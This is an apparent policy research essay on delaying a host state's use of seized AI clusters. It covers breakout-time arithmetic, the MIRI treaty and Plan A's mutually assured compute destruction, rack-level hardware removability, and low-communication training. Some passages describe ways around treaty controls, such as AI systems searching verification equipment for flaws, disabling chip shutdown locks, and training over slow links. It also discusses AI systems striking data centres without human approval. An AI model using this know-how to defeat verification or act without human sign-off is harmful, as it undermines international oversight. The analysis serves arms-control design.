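# Physical separation and built-in disabling of AI clusters to slow their use after seizure

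## What a seized AI cluster is worth and what delay can buy

An AI cluster is a large group of accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic of AI training and use) connected by fast networks so that they can all work on one task. Companies train their most capable AI models on clusters of tens of thousands of accelerators or more. Several proposals for an international agreement on AI would gather such chips into monitored sites, some of them in foreign countries, where inspectors could check what the chips are doing. The country where a cluster is located, called the host state, could then expel the inspectors and keep the cluster.

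The same worry applies to commercial projects that involve no treaty. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that hosting such data centres may give states leverage over the United States. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* lists trying to seize the chips among the Gulf governments' options.

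A denial measure is any arrangement, in place before a seizure, that keeps the hardware from working immediately afterward. The parties to an agreement could store essential parts elsewhere, leave the cluster partly unassembled, or build in a way to disable or destroy it. The value of the resulting delay depends on how long the host would need anyway and how fast other states can react.

### The parts of a cluster and the people who run it

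xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, shows what such a site contains. Lockwood describes more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators, mounted eight to a board with one board per server, for a total of about 12,500 servers. Each H100 has fast memory in its package. Each server has eight network cards for traffic between accelerators and a ninth for other traffic, which probably feed three layers of switches. The eight servers in each liquid-cooled rack share a unit that circulates coolant and a heat exchanger in the rear door. Transformers, generators and cooling plant stand outside the computer halls, and Brookings notes that losing any of these can take a large cluster offline.

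Hardware in a cluster this large breaks all the time. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that moves data between accelerators, estimates how often the links between network cards and switches fail. If each link lasts five years on average, or about 44,000 hours, the first failure among 100,000 links comes after less than half an hour, and one failed part can halt the whole training job. Meta counted 419 interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model, according to *Mycroft* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures* gives the rate as one failure every three hours on a cluster of 16,384 accelerators. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports one every 18 minutes at that larger scale.

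The same engineers found that a simple restart at that size can take up to five minutes to find replacement machines and then about 200 seconds to reopen the connections between accelerators. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) reports that the second step takes more than four minutes with Nvidia's standard software. An operator who loses eight minutes after every 18 minutes of work wastes nearly a third of the cluster's time, not counting any work the failure erased. The large developers have written their own software to avoid most of that loss.

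A cluster's operators also know which machines are unreliable. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes running diagnostic tools on servers before a language model's training run to find defective hardware, unstable networks and slow machines. It also describes excluding servers that have failed before, because those tend to fail again even after repair. A host state that seized the building without the maintenance records would have to find the bad machines itself.

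Seized hardware is of little use for frontier work on its own, because someone must also supply the training software, the data and experienced staff. The exception is when the site's storage holds the weights of a finished model (the numbers it learned in training) in readable form. The host can then run that model without training anything, and can copy the files to chips elsewhere. No measure that acts on the accelerators prevents this copying, so a delay in hardware matters only where the weights are absent, encrypted or erased.

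Planners should probably not rely much on the host's lack of skill. Some host states have AI companies of their own, and a host that planned a seizure could hire people first. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faces a similar problem with nuclear material. It sets its detection times on the assumption that a cheating state already has every facility it needs and has rehearsed the process with dummy materials, as the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains. The equivalent assumption for a cluster is that the host has software, data and technicians ready before the seizure.

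### Four kinds of denial measure

With separate storage, some parts that the cluster needs are kept in another place or in another party's custody. The host has to seize those parts too, buy replacements, or find a workable substitute. The delay therefore depends on the market for the parts. The host waits only for a shipment if dealers in a neighbouring country stock them, but the wait could be very long if the only manufacturer's government is on the other side of the dispute.

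With partial assembly, all the parts are on site but some of the work is unfinished. The host needs no supplier, only technicians and time to install, cable and test the parts. Up to a point, it can finish sooner by hiring more technicians.

Disabling makes the hardware unusable until it is restored with time, parts or a key. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) mentions proposals under which the parties would hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt it by withholding a key. A host without the key must find a way around the lock or replace whatever enforces it. Estimates of the delay are least certain here, because nobody can tell a lock with an undiscovered flaw from one without.

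Destruction in place makes the hardware permanently unusable. The host cannot restore it and must obtain new machines, so the delay can last indefinitely if nobody will sell it accelerators. However, a false trigger (an activation when no seizure has occurred) also destroys the owner's property.

Losing any part of a cluster except the accelerators would delay a host by at most roughly the time it takes to build a new site, because the host could install the seized chips there. Finke gives about four months for the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far and 12 months for the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale. Most hosts would be slower than the record, but a planner who wants a safe estimate should assume a time close to it.

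### The timing model

Breakout time is the time from seizure to a stated prohibited result, such as a finished training run of a given size. It has two parts:

breakout time = restoration delay + training time

Training time is the size of the run divided by the speed of the cluster. The restoration delay takes more care. If separate teams can work on all the repairs at once, the host waits for the slowest repair and then for integration and testing, when the technicians bring the whole system up together:

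restoration delay = longest single repair + integration and testing

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the host needs 10 days to replace missing switches, five to refit coolant pumps and three to reinstall software, all done at the same time, and then four days for testing. The delay is 14 days, the 10 for the switches plus the four for testing, with or without the pump measure. Adding another measure that takes nine days to undo would also leave the delay at 14 days, however much it cost to install.

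A host restoring a cluster must finish every repair it needs, so the longest repair determines the delay. Burglary protection differs because an intruder can choose the weakest point. *Intrusion Detection Misconception* explains that a defensive layer in a building delays an intruder only as long as the component that is quickest to get through, so a thick wall with a thin door provides only the door's delay.

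The rule has two qualifications. First, some repairs must follow one another, so their times add up. Nobody can test a network before the power is on, and the same few specialists may have to do two jobs. Second, the planner may misjudge the longest repair. If the host turns out to have a warehouse full of switches, the five-day pump repair becomes the longest, and disabling the pumps preserves part of the delay. Shorter measures are insurance against such errors, though they add nothing if the longest one performs as expected.

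### An example site

An H100-class accelerator can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Training never uses the full speed. At an assumed 40 percent utilisation, a site with 100,000 of these accelerators delivers 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The example site could reach that limit in 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours. Patel and Nishball (2024) estimate in *100,000 H100 Clusters* that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A run five times that size, 10²⁶ FLOP, would take the site about 29 days. The table adds restoration delays of one week and four months, the latter being Finke's figure for the fastest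 construction.

| Size of run | Training time alone | Breakout time with a 7-day delay | Breakout time with a 120-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 hours | 7.3 days | 120 days |
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5.8 days | 12.8 days | 126 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 28.9 days | 35.9 days | 149 days |

At the lower limit, the restoration delay makes up nearly all of the breakout time. Without a denial measure, the host could seize the site in the morning and finish the run by evening. A week's delay would make the breakout time 25 times as long. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the run already takes a month, so the same delay adds only a quarter.

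These training times depend on the assumptions used. When Scher and colleagues estimate the cost of training runs, they assume 50 percent utilisation and an 8-bit number format, in which an H100 runs about twice as fast. Under those assumptions, the site reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours and 10²⁶ in less than 12 days, and the week's delay adds 60 percent to the larger run. A less skilled operator would take longer. If restarting takes eight minutes after every failure, the 29-day run takes about 42 days, so poor software alone could delay the host by more than the week gained from the denial measure. The seven-hour run would take about three hours longer.

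The host does not have to use the whole cluster. With 10,000 of the 100,000 accelerators, it reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in 69 hours, on a system small enough to fail far less often. A measure that destroyed nine chips in ten would therefore lengthen the 10²⁴ run from seven hours to just under three days. If the host reassembles only part of the cluster, the relevant delay is the time it needs to get the first few thousand accelerators working. For 10²⁶ FLOP, the same loss of chips would lengthen training from 29 days to 289. Cutting the number of usable chips thus slows the larger run far more than a short delay does, but a measure aimed at the smaller run has to cover nearly every chip on the site.

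### Response time

Delay is useful only if someone acts during it. Response time is the time other states need to detect a seizure, decide what to do and act. A denial measure prevents the prohibited result only if it makes the breakout time longer than the response time.

Engineers who protect nuclear sites have used this comparison for decades. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2024), a US nuclear weapons laboratory, measure time from detection, after which the guards must arrive before the intruder can finish. Delay before detection does not help the guards, hence the slogan "there is no delay without detection". Oak Ridge National Laboratory's training course *Facility Characterization* adds that an alarm counts as detection only after somebody has assessed it, and classes delay before detection as mere deterrence.

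An open seizure is easy to detect because inspectors lose access to the site. Assessing it might take longer if the host claims there is a fire or safety emergency. The greater danger is that the host starts work before the seizure. If it has secretly stockpiled the missing switches for a year, or copied a key, it has already completed the longest repair.

The later stages, decision and action, depend on what the other states intend to do. In the nuclear talks with Iran, the United States and its partners settled on a breakout time of at least one year. The Wisconsin Project's *What Does a One Year Breakout Really Mean* traces the figure to Gary Samore, a former White House official, who suggested it in January 2014, arguing that a year's notice would leave "more than enough time to destroy the facility". By October, Secretary of State John Kerry was presenting a year as the standard without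 mentioning force. The assumption was that a year would be enough to detect a violation, try new sanctions and, if those failed, strike. The physicist Robert Goldston called it "illusory" to expect sanctions to change a government's mind within a year, and the Wisconsin Project concluded that the benchmark relied on the threat of military action even if its supporters did not say so.

This applies even more strongly to a seized cluster. The record construction job took four months, a third of the time that Goldston thought too short for sanctions. If other states would respond only with economic pressure, a delay of about this length would probably not last long enough for the pressure to work. If they are prepared to cut the site's power or strike it, a week or a month might be enough, provided they have decided in advance to do so.

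A margin that is adequate when the parties sign an agreement may later become inadequate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development while one of them is tempted to advance in secret. The leading country keeps its lead only if detection and response together take less time than its rival needs to catch up. In Gan's example, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two, because the stock of computing power keeps growing. If a violation began in month 12 and was detected ten months later, it would meet a one-year detection standard, but the rival would already have caught up. The model's inputs are assumptions. A seized cluster does not grow by itself, but its host may well accumulate spare parts, trained people and other chips.

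Gan's model also distinguishes between deterring a violation and stopping one. With its illustrative payoffs, a 32 percent chance of timely discovery is enough to make cheating unattractive, even though a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Likewise, a restoration delay could discourage a seizure even if it were too short to guarantee a response.

### Breakout time in an AI pause

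Nuclear "breakout" commonly means the time a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020). Moniz, the US energy secretary who helped negotiate the 2015 agreement with Iran, said the agreement lengthened that time from a couple of months to at least a year.

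The Arms Control Association advises caution with such numbers because they measure a country's capability but not its intent, often assume the worst case, and cover only the time needed to produce fissile material, which is not yet a weapon. Thielmann argued that negotiators should also consider "effective breakout", because the narrow definition does not cover the whole path to a bomb. A finished training run is a similarly incomplete milestone, since the developer still has to refine and test the model before it does anything dangerous, and the first attempt may disappoint.

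An essay of September 2026 applies this idea to an AI pause. It proposes capping permitted AI at a level from which a skilled and well-funded team would still need a long time to build AI that improves its own successors without human help or enables attacks with biological weapons. It calls for an estimated breakout time of at least two to three years, because AI progress, unlike uranium enrichment, speeds itself up, which makes estimates highly uncertain. An estimate of three years that proves to be one is far safer than an estimate of one year that proves to be four months. The essay also puts self-improving AI only one or two years away at current rates, so meeting the target would mean reducing current capabilities by cutting the number of chips that anyone may hold and destroying the weights of some of the strongest existing models.

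That target of two to three years covers all the research, failed experiments and repeated training runs needed to get from permitted to dangerous capabilities. A four-month delay in restoring a seized site would make up between a ninth and a sixth of that time, and it would occur only once, at the start, however many training runs follow. A host with other chips at home can continue its research on them while technicians repair the seized cluster, so some of the four months would then add nothing to the total.

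## Two treaty proposals: the MIRI agreement and AI 2040's Plan A

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft international agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task). In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to approach superintelligence slowly and under mutual inspection. Both proposals would gather the world's AI chips into known, monitored sites, and both rely on other states being able to destroy those chips if a party breaks the deal. MIRI's agreement would let large clusters stay where they are, while Plan A would move them within striking distance of the owner's rival.

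### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that bans training runs using more than 10²⁴ FLOP in total and requires its approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. To enforce these limits, the coalition would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. (One H100-equivalent is as much computing power as a single Nvidia H100 provides.) Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would also cover organizations much smaller than the frontier companies. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips.

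The drafters explain why they set the limit at 16 in notes to the treaty's Article V on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence. A cluster of that size could reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. A lower limit would be harder to enforce because small clusters are hard to find. The table extends their calculation to larger clusters and adds their view of how easily authorities could find each one.

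| H100s in one cluster | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Ease of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Challenging |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Perhaps quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Easy |

Under Article V, a large data centre may keep its location, chips and private owner if the national government and the treaty's inspection agency oversee it. Owners of smaller clusters may have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors then have fewer sites to watch, but whoever controls one of those sites can seize more chips. A 16-chip cluster would need two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, while a thousand such clusters networked together would need about 17 hours.

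When a company owns a cluster abroad, such as an American company's data centre in the Gulf, the government that oversees it under Article V is also the one that could seize it. The inspection agency would notice an open seizure, but it would have no means of its own to keep control of the building.

The parties could reduce this danger by keeping the chips in separate groups. Apart from work unrelated to AI, the agreement mainly permits running old models, which takes far fewer chips working together than training a new one. A site divided into unconnected groups of 1,000 chips could probably still do most of its permitted work. A host that seized the site would need 12 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP with one group, unless it first installed the missing network. The notes to Article V do not cover this option or any other way of storing parts separately.

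The drafters say that gathering the chips would make it easier for other parties to destroy them, which might become necessary under Article XII if a party "persists in violating the treaty". They decided against requiring sites to be far from cities, partly because they think other states could probably shut down a data centre without much collateral damage.

Timing is a bigger problem than location. A party that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, long before anyone could establish that it was persisting. Destroying the site after that would prevent larger runs but not the first. The threat of destruction might still deter the party from expelling the inspectors. If it did not, stopping the first run would require either a decision made in advance to destroy the site or a cluster that could not start so quickly.

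The drafters mention that inspectors could verify that chips are powered off if they are not safe to use. Their notes leave open whether these chips would stay cabled in their racks or be stored in crates. A host would need far longer to put crated chips to use.

Some chips may have to sit in crates in any case. The proposal expects intelligence services to locate the large data centres within days or weeks, but gathering the smaller clusters could take longer because the receiving sites may have to expand. It also considers a staged version, in which countries would declare and centralise data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. This would suit the inspectors' limited capacity but would give states more time to hide chips. Chips that arrive before their new hall is ready could stay in storage, with the inspectors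 holding the parts that connect them.

Secure remote controls built into the chips might eventually make some of these arrangements unnecessary. The drafters think such controls are probably two to five years away, so an agreement signed soon would have to rely on physical custody for its first years.

### Plan A and mutually assured compute destruction

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) presents Plan A as a year-by-year story, intended as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. Companies then publish all their AI research, dozens of them catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. In their announcement of the scenario, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) put the arrival of superintelligence without the deal at 2030.

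The two governments do not trust each other, so the deal has to hold even if both try to cheat. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* lists the main steps. The governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and send new and existing chips to secure data centres that each side can audit. Joint control of supply is feasible because only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design AI chips.

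Inspection alone would not stop a government that decided to break the deal openly. For that case the plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction". *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, describes how it works. The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips stop working unless they keep receiving encrypted "continue" messages from China. If China detects a violation, it destroys the data centres and stops sending the messages. China's data centres are in Canada, and their chips depend on messages from the United States in the same way.

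The idea resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a form of deterrence described earlier by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). They modelled it on nuclear mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because the other could still strike back. If a state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, through anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues consider such sabotage relatively easy. They also recommend building data centres away from cities, which MIRI's drafters chose not to require, and letting rivals see some of what happens inside.

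Plan A makes this threat a term of the agreement. In the earlier proposal, a saboteur has to find the project and reach it on enemy territory. Under Plan A, the owner discloses the location, builds within the rival's reach and gives the rival an off switch. The damage would also be much greater, because nearly all the computing power that either side has added since the deal would be at risk, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind sabotaging a destabilising project.

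Putting clusters abroad also exposes them to seizure. Mongolia borders only Russia and China, and Chinese troops can probably reach a site that Chinese missiles can reach quickly. The need for "continue" messages would keep Mongolia from using captured American chips, but it would not hinder China, which sends the messages. The United States could likewise keep Chinese chips running if it captured them in Canada. An owner that fears capture by its rival therefore needs a safeguard that the rival does not control, such as a second lock whose key the owner keeps at home.

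### Cold storage

According to Forethought, Plan A also has countries hold some compute (computing power) in "cold storage", where it is not under threat of destruction, in amounts that match what they had before the deal. The United States holds 80 percent of this reserve, China 8 percent and the rest of the world 12 percent.

Forethought calculates from the plan's figures that the world's compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and the start of 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. If the reserve stays at its original size, it would be about 1 percent of the world's compute in 2033 and 0.01 percent in 2040. It would still be dangerous, because in the scenario roughly the same amount of compute would have been enough to reach superintelligence in 2030 without the deal, and anyone who used the reserve later would also have years of published research.

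Forethought doesn't estimate how soon the reserve could run, and "cold storage" could mean either a finished data centre with the power off or a warehouse of boxed chips. The difference would matter a great deal, because the reserve would be most of the AI hardware left after mutual destruction. A country with its chips already in racks might resume work within days, while one that still had to build a data centre might need at least the four months that Finke gives for the fastest construction so far.

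Each side would then have a reason to prepare empty halls in secret. The agreement could counter this by specifying how the reserve is stored, for example with the chips in one country and their network equipment in another. Both sides would then face a similar minimum delay before they could use it, and inspectors could check the arrangement by counting boxes. However, each owner would have to accept that the reserve it keeps in case the deal breaks down could not work without parts held by someone else.

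### Forethought's three objections

Forethought compares the computing power that builds up under Plan A to dry tinder because it fears an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves their successors, so that progress speeds itself up. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes this process about five times as fast. An explosion that would take a year with the 2030 stock of compute would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The table adds restoration delays of one week and four months to those times.

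| Year | Compute relative to 2030 | Explosion alone | With a 7-day delay | With a 120-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 365 days | 372 days | 485 days |
| 2033 | 100 | 15 days | 22 days | 135 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 14 hours | 7.6 days | 121 days |

A week's delay in 2040 would multiply the available time by 13, but only for hardware that somebody has to restore first. The United States would already be running the clusters in Mongolia for permitted work, so it could start a secret intelligence explosion on them with no delay for unpacking or connecting hardware. Separate storage and partial assembly would therefore protect the reserve but not the working clusters, where the parties would have to rely on disabling or destruction.

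Forethought first doubts that the other side would detect a violation in time. If detection took several days, the intelligence explosion might already be over, or the violator might have copied out its model weights and research findings just before losing the data centres, giving it a head start in the race to rebuild. Forethought thinks reliable detection would be very hard because the violator might compromise the verification equipment and could use millions of expert-level AI systems to search that equipment for weaknesses. It proposes that AI systems worldwide have safeguards against helping with such a search.

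Only the part of a physical delay that comes after detection is useful, so the delay does not help against a country that secretly starts using working clusters. It does help with the reserve, because assembling stored chips takes trucks, crates and crews. Inspectors or satellites can see these when the work begins, so nearly the whole delay can be useful. A reserve that is slow to assemble would also limit what the violator gains from copied weights. Once its data centres are gone, it needs other chips to run the weights. If those take four months to assemble, the weights are of little use until then, though the violator would still be ahead afterwards.

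Forethought also objects that destruction could come too late even after quick detection. By the time China decided to strike, the United States might have disrupted Chinese forces, flown in troops to defend the data centres and secretly disabled the chips' shutdown mechanisms. Forethought suggests keeping the owner's military away from the data centres and the area around the host country. Another difficulty would arise if a third AI power, such as Europe, caught up. Some of Europe's data centres would presumably be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could not destroy all of Europe's compute alone, so it would have to trust China to destroy the rest, and China and Europe might be cheating together.

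Delay would help most here, provided that something stops the chips. If China stops the messages and the chips shut down until technicians replace parts, China gains days to overcome the defenders before the chips can be used again. If the owner has disabled the lock beforehand, China gains nothing. Removing network switches would be harder to fake, because an inspector can see that a switch is missing far more easily than that a lock still works. But a training cluster cannot train models without its switches, and Plan A depends on larger and larger training runs, so its parties could not divide the clusters into unconnected groups, as the parties to MIRI's agreement perhaps could. Extra delay for Europe's chips would give the United States more time to persuade China to strike, but no way to reach the chips itself.

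Forethought's main concern is whether the injured state would choose to strike. In nuclear deterrence, the threat of Russian retaliation deters the United States from attacking Russia. Likewise, the threat of American retaliation against China's data centres would deter China from destroying American ones. Both countries would lose their data centres if China carried out its threat, but would keep them if it joined the race instead.

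China might even fall further behind by acting. The scenario gives the United States 35 percent of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20 percent, a ratio of just under two to one. If only the reserves were left, the ratio would be ten to one. China would also have to destroy the American chip factories and the robots that could quickly rebuild them, and the United States would do the same in return. By then these factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought expects enormous pressure against such a step, and points to Nvidia's lobbying against US export controls as an early, smaller example. It adds that presidents change and public support for a pause may fade.

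Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, makes the related complaint that although Plan A explains in detail how governments would see all compute use and hold each other in a stalemate, it contains no real decision procedures. Their absence would probably make hesitation more likely in a crisis.

Physical delay answers only a small part of this third objection. Forethought warns that a few days of deliberation could be fatal, but if restoring the chips took a week or more, governments would have time to deliberate once the chips had stopped. The delay would also weaken the case for Forethought's suggestion to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. A false trigger could destroy most of an economy, and governments with a week to decide would have less reason to accept that risk.

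The extra days would not change what China stands to lose, though, and opponents of action could use them to argue for doing nothing. China might be more likely to act if its response were reversible. If it stopped the messages and could resume them after a settlement, it would risk far less than by bombing the sites, even if the United States stopped its own messages in return. But the chips would have to stay disabled until the two sides settled, so the lock would have to withstand a determined owner for weeks or months.

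The AI Futures Project knew about the dry tinder problem before publication, since Forethought's writer had raised it in comments on a draft. The writer says mutual destruction is central to Plan A because of this problem. Forethought thinks the project is unsure whether its approach is safer than the alternative. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026), published the day after the scenario, acknowledges a great deal of remaining uncertainty and calls for more research into whether the plan is feasible and desirable.

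Forethought leans towards a different approach, which is to ban the building of new compute and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. It concedes that software advances leak to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that very large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than smaller ones whose reasoning people cannot read. But governments could still add chips later if this approach failed, while they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. Holding the world's compute at its 2033 level instead of its 2040 level would lengthen the hypothetical explosion from 14 hours to about two weeks. A two-week restoration delay would gain about as much time, but only for chips that were idle when the violation began. A smaller stock of chips would also slow a violator whose clusters were already running.

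## Which parts of an AI rack can be stored apart

Storing part of a cluster elsewhere delays a host state only if the cluster cannot work without that part and the host cannot quickly find another. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a current design, few parts meet both conditions. According to Nvidia's datasheet, each rack holds 72 accelerators and 36 general-purpose processors, which feed the accelerators data. The electronics sit on flat trays that technicians can slide in and out. Tom's Hardware's *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's engineering superlab* counts 18 compute trays, which hold these chips, and nine switch trays, which connect them.

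Inside the rack, switch trays connect the 72 accelerators through NVLink, a fast Nvidia networking technology. A separate cluster network connects the racks to each other through network cards and either Ethernet or InfiniBand switches, as Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* explains.

At 16-bit precision, one rack has about as much computing power as 290 H100s, so roughly 350 racks would match the example site of 100,000 H100s. They would contain 6,300 compute trays and 3,150 switch trays. Even without a cluster network, a single rack at 40 percent utilisation would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's proposed agreement, in about 100 days.

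### Accelerators and memory

Each accelerator has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds the model's numbers while the accelerator works on them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM by stacking memory chips. A packaging plant then mounts several stacks beside the accelerator's computing chip on a shared base, joins them to it with thousands of microscopic connections, and seals the gaps with resin. Because the stacks do not sit in sockets, removing one would mean prying or melting it off, which would probably ruin the accelerator.

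Nvidia accepts this because the short connections are very fast. HBM supplies each Rubin accelerator with up to 22 terabytes of data per second. The processor's own memory supplies 1.2, so a host could not make up for missing HBM with ordinary memory.

The parties could therefore keep HBM apart only by holding the chips back before packaging. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, also does much of this packaging. A host that seized bare chips would need HBM and a packaging plant, and building the plant could take years. But bare chips cannot do any permitted work, and their owner would also have to wait for packaging before using them. Storing chips unpackaged might suit newly made chips that a treaty keeps out of use, but it does not help with a working cluster.

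"Separating the memory" of a finished rack must mean something else, perhaps removing the processors' memory. A Vera Rubin rack has 54 terabytes of this memory, on small modules that technicians can remove. A tray cannot work without these modules, because a processor needs memory to start and the accelerators on its board depend on that processor. The modules for all 350 racks would probably fit in a few vans.

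The host could hide them just as easily. The three companies that make HBM also make these modules, and the host could buy them from dealers or take them out of other servers with the same processor. Nvidia also sells Rubin accelerators in groups of eight for servers with x86 processors, the kind in most data centres. Those servers use memory that is sold almost everywhere, so removing it would delay the host much less.

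The option does not exist on Nvidia's previous generation, Blackwell, because the processor memory is soldered to the board. Lenovo's *Hardware replacement procedures* for a Blackwell rack covers 15 kinds of part, from drives to the busbar that distributes power, but not accelerators or processor memory. The parties would therefore have to take away the whole compute tray to remove either one.

Storage drives are the easiest parts to remove. Lenovo lets ordinary staff pull the main drives while the rack is running, though a smaller internal drive requires a trained technician. A host could replace the drives almost at once, but the new ones would not contain the old data. If the owner fears that the host will copy a finished model, removing the drives gives more protection than removing any network part, as long as no other copy remains on site.

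The parties could also store the compute trays in another country. The host would then have no accelerators, and if Nvidia refused to sell it any, the delay could last indefinitely. Nobody could use the site while the trays were away, so this arrangement makes sense for an idle reserve such as the one in Plan A, where 6,300 trays in one country and their racks in another would be easy to count.

### Switch trays, cables and optics

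Switch trays look ideal for separate storage. They plug into connectors at the back of the rack, and operators of Vera Rubin racks can swap one while the rack keeps running. Only Nvidia designs the trays for these racks. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) names rival rack systems from AMD, Amazon and Google, but their switches would not work in an Nvidia rack.

On Blackwell racks, Lenovo lets only technicians it has certified remove a switch tray, according to *NVLink switch tray replacement (trained technician only)*. The equipment listed in Lenovo's *Remove an NVLink switch tray* includes a mechanical lift, a pump, a cylinder of nitrogen, connector covers and a spill kit, because coolant runs through the trays. Vera Rubin trays have no hoses or internal cables, and Nvidia claims that technicians can assemble and service them 18 times faster than Blackwell trays. A host that had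 the missing trays could also put them back faster.

The parties would have to remove all nine switch trays from every rack. A rack keeps working while an operator swaps one tray, so it can evidently run with eight, and perhaps with fewer at lower speed. The parties would also have to account for spares, because the owner of 3,150 switch trays will keep some on site for repairs. A host that wanted only ten working racks would need 90 trays. A truck could carry them, and the host could collect them over several years from other data centres, much as Iran could keep undeclared centrifuge parts.

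The switch trays plug into cartridges that hold 5,000 copper cables. Lenovo's technicians can also replace these cartridges. They fit no other product, but they contain no advanced chips, so a country with a good electronics industry could probably copy one from a sample within months. It could not copy the switch chip without an advanced chip factory. Storing the cartridges away from the switch trays would still help if the host had hidden one of the two.

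However, the host may be able to do without NVLink, because the accelerators can also exchange data through their network cards. According to Nvidia, the network inside the rack can carry a total of 260 terabytes per second, and the connections leading out of it can carry 28.8, about a ninth as much. xAI's Colossus already trains models on servers with only eight accelerators each, so each accelerator can reach most of the others only over the cluster network. Without the switch trays, a host would probably have to change its software and accept slower training, but it could begin training within days or weeks.

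To prevent that, the parties would also have to remove the cluster network, whose parts are much easier to replace. Cisco, Arista, Huawei and others make Ethernet switches. Many companies, several of them Chinese, make the plug-in optical modules that turn electrical signals into light for the longer cables. Nvidia builds the optics into its newest Ethernet switch, so the parties could not store the two separately. However, the host could use another company's switch with ordinary modules.

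The parties could also remove the network cards, which Lenovo fits in standard expansion slots in its Blackwell compute tray. A Vera Rubin compute tray has eight network cards for traffic between accelerators, plus a separate data processor that Nvidia rates at 800 gigabits per second. If the parties removed only the eight cards, the tray could still connect through the data processor, thousands of times faster than most home connections.

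### Running models without the cluster network

Running a trained model requires far less communication than training one. A Vera Rubin rack has 20.7 terabytes of HBM, and a model with a trillion parameters (weights) takes up about one terabyte at 8-bit precision, so each rack could run very large models by itself. If the host has the weights, removing the cluster network would hardly hinder it from running models on each of the example site's 350 racks.

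*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes using this difference to allow inference but prevent training. Inspectors would let perhaps 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only very slowly with anything else. Text could get in and out, but not the large volumes of data that training requires. This works while inspectors control the cables. After a seizure, the host can lay new ones, which would need little capacity because methods exist for training over the internet.

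### Training over slow links

In ordinary training, each group of accelerators works on different data, and all the groups exchange corrections to the model before any group takes the next step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way over typical home connections would take 5,000 years.

DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, reduces the traffic by making the exchanges less frequent:

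1. Every group starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each group trains its copy alone for tens or hundreds of steps.
3. It sends out only the difference between its weights at the start and at the end.
4. The groups average these differences, update the shared model and begin the next round from it.

Developers can also compress the differences. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers, rounded to two bits each, and carried the rest over to the next round. This made the messages more than 146 times smaller.

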